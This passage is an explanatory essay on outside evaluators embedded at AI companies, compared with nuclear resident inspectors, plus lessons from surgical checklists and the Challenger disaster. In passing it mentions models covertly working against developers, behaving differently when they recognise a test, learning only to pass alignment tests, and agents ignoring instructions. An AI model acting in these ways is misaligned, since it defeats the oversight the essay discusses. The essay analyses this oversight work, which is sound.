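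Individual companies have moved faster on inspection. Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company is using it, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore need to see how a company trains and monitors its models.

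In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks.

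METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore could not fully check METR's conclusions.

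OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR is searching for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training. The table compares three of the AI arrangements with resident inspection at a reactor.

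| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole plant, its staff and records | Broad, similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed topics; six people for four months | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks |
| Independence | Government employees with no shares in the utility | Non-profit; access depends on Anthropic | Access depends on OpenAI | Unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff |
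| Publication | The NRC publishes most findings | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can close the plant | None | None | None, but can appeal to a board committee |

Transluce acknowledges these limits in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release and so could act on evidence that the public never sees.

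Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain the conditions it works under. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

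In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The comparison with bank inspectors is misleading here, because a bank can't remove government inspectors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which shows some independence, but a finding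 that threatened a major launch would be a harder test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger rules, under which auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the companies they audit. A separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also describes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from a larger role for auditors.

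### Can nuclear lessons carry over to AI?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for ways to govern AI. Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. The works in the last group, which is the closest to reactor safety, recommend a strong safety culture, a regulator with technical expertise, clear liability and a system for investigating accidents. One suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic about adapting proven methods.

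Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a model can fail in far more ways than a reactor, which does one job in one place. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first. Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. It also changes faster than most institutions can respond, and a company may modify a model a week after an inspector approves it.

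Some of these differences are smaller than they look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a finished model is intangible, but points out that training a leading one takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. If past trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large reactors. Inspectors could find a site that large, but their task would be much harder once somebody had published or stolen the finished model.

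A poor understanding of AI is a more serious obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests when training has only taught the model to pass them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine and aviation, where people agree far more about what a test should measure. INPO also had to write many of its standards as it went along, but its inspectors knew how a reactor worked, whereas AI evaluators have to develop the science while they inspect the companies.

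Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so governments should expect a similar reaction to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project despite its strict security. Toby Ord concludes from this that an AI developer shouldn't postpone safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind. The nuclear precedent also gives people terms for discussing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange.

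This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. A comparison can teach us something even when the two cases differ, so learning from it doesn't show that a nuclear institution would work for AI. Hatz also included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and people who consider the comparison useless are less likely to write such works.

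### When safety checks become symbolic

Even a sensible practice can lose its value when people adopt it only to satisfy a rule. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Surgery offers some evidence of this risk. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a 19-item safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, mostly because the province required them to report their use, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklists almost every time, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The first study may also have overstated the benefit.

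An organisation can also get used to warnings. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, applies the lessons of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster to AI. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals on earlier space shuttle flights, but NASA's managers took the shuttles' safe return as evidence of a safety margin. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of faults the "normalization of deviance". Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million at the managers' figure and about 39% at the engineers' figure.

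AI companies could make the same mistake with agents that break rules but do no damage. If a company fixes each case without asking why the agent ignored its instructions, its staff may start to see this behaviour as normal. Outside evaluators can help because they haven't grown used to it, but only if the company gives them enough time and access.

The essay recommends the United States Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a better model. The navy created it after losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, and has not lost a certified submarine since. The USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, had not been certified. The navy had postponed the required work so that the submarine could return to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so nobody knows whether that work would have saved the crew.
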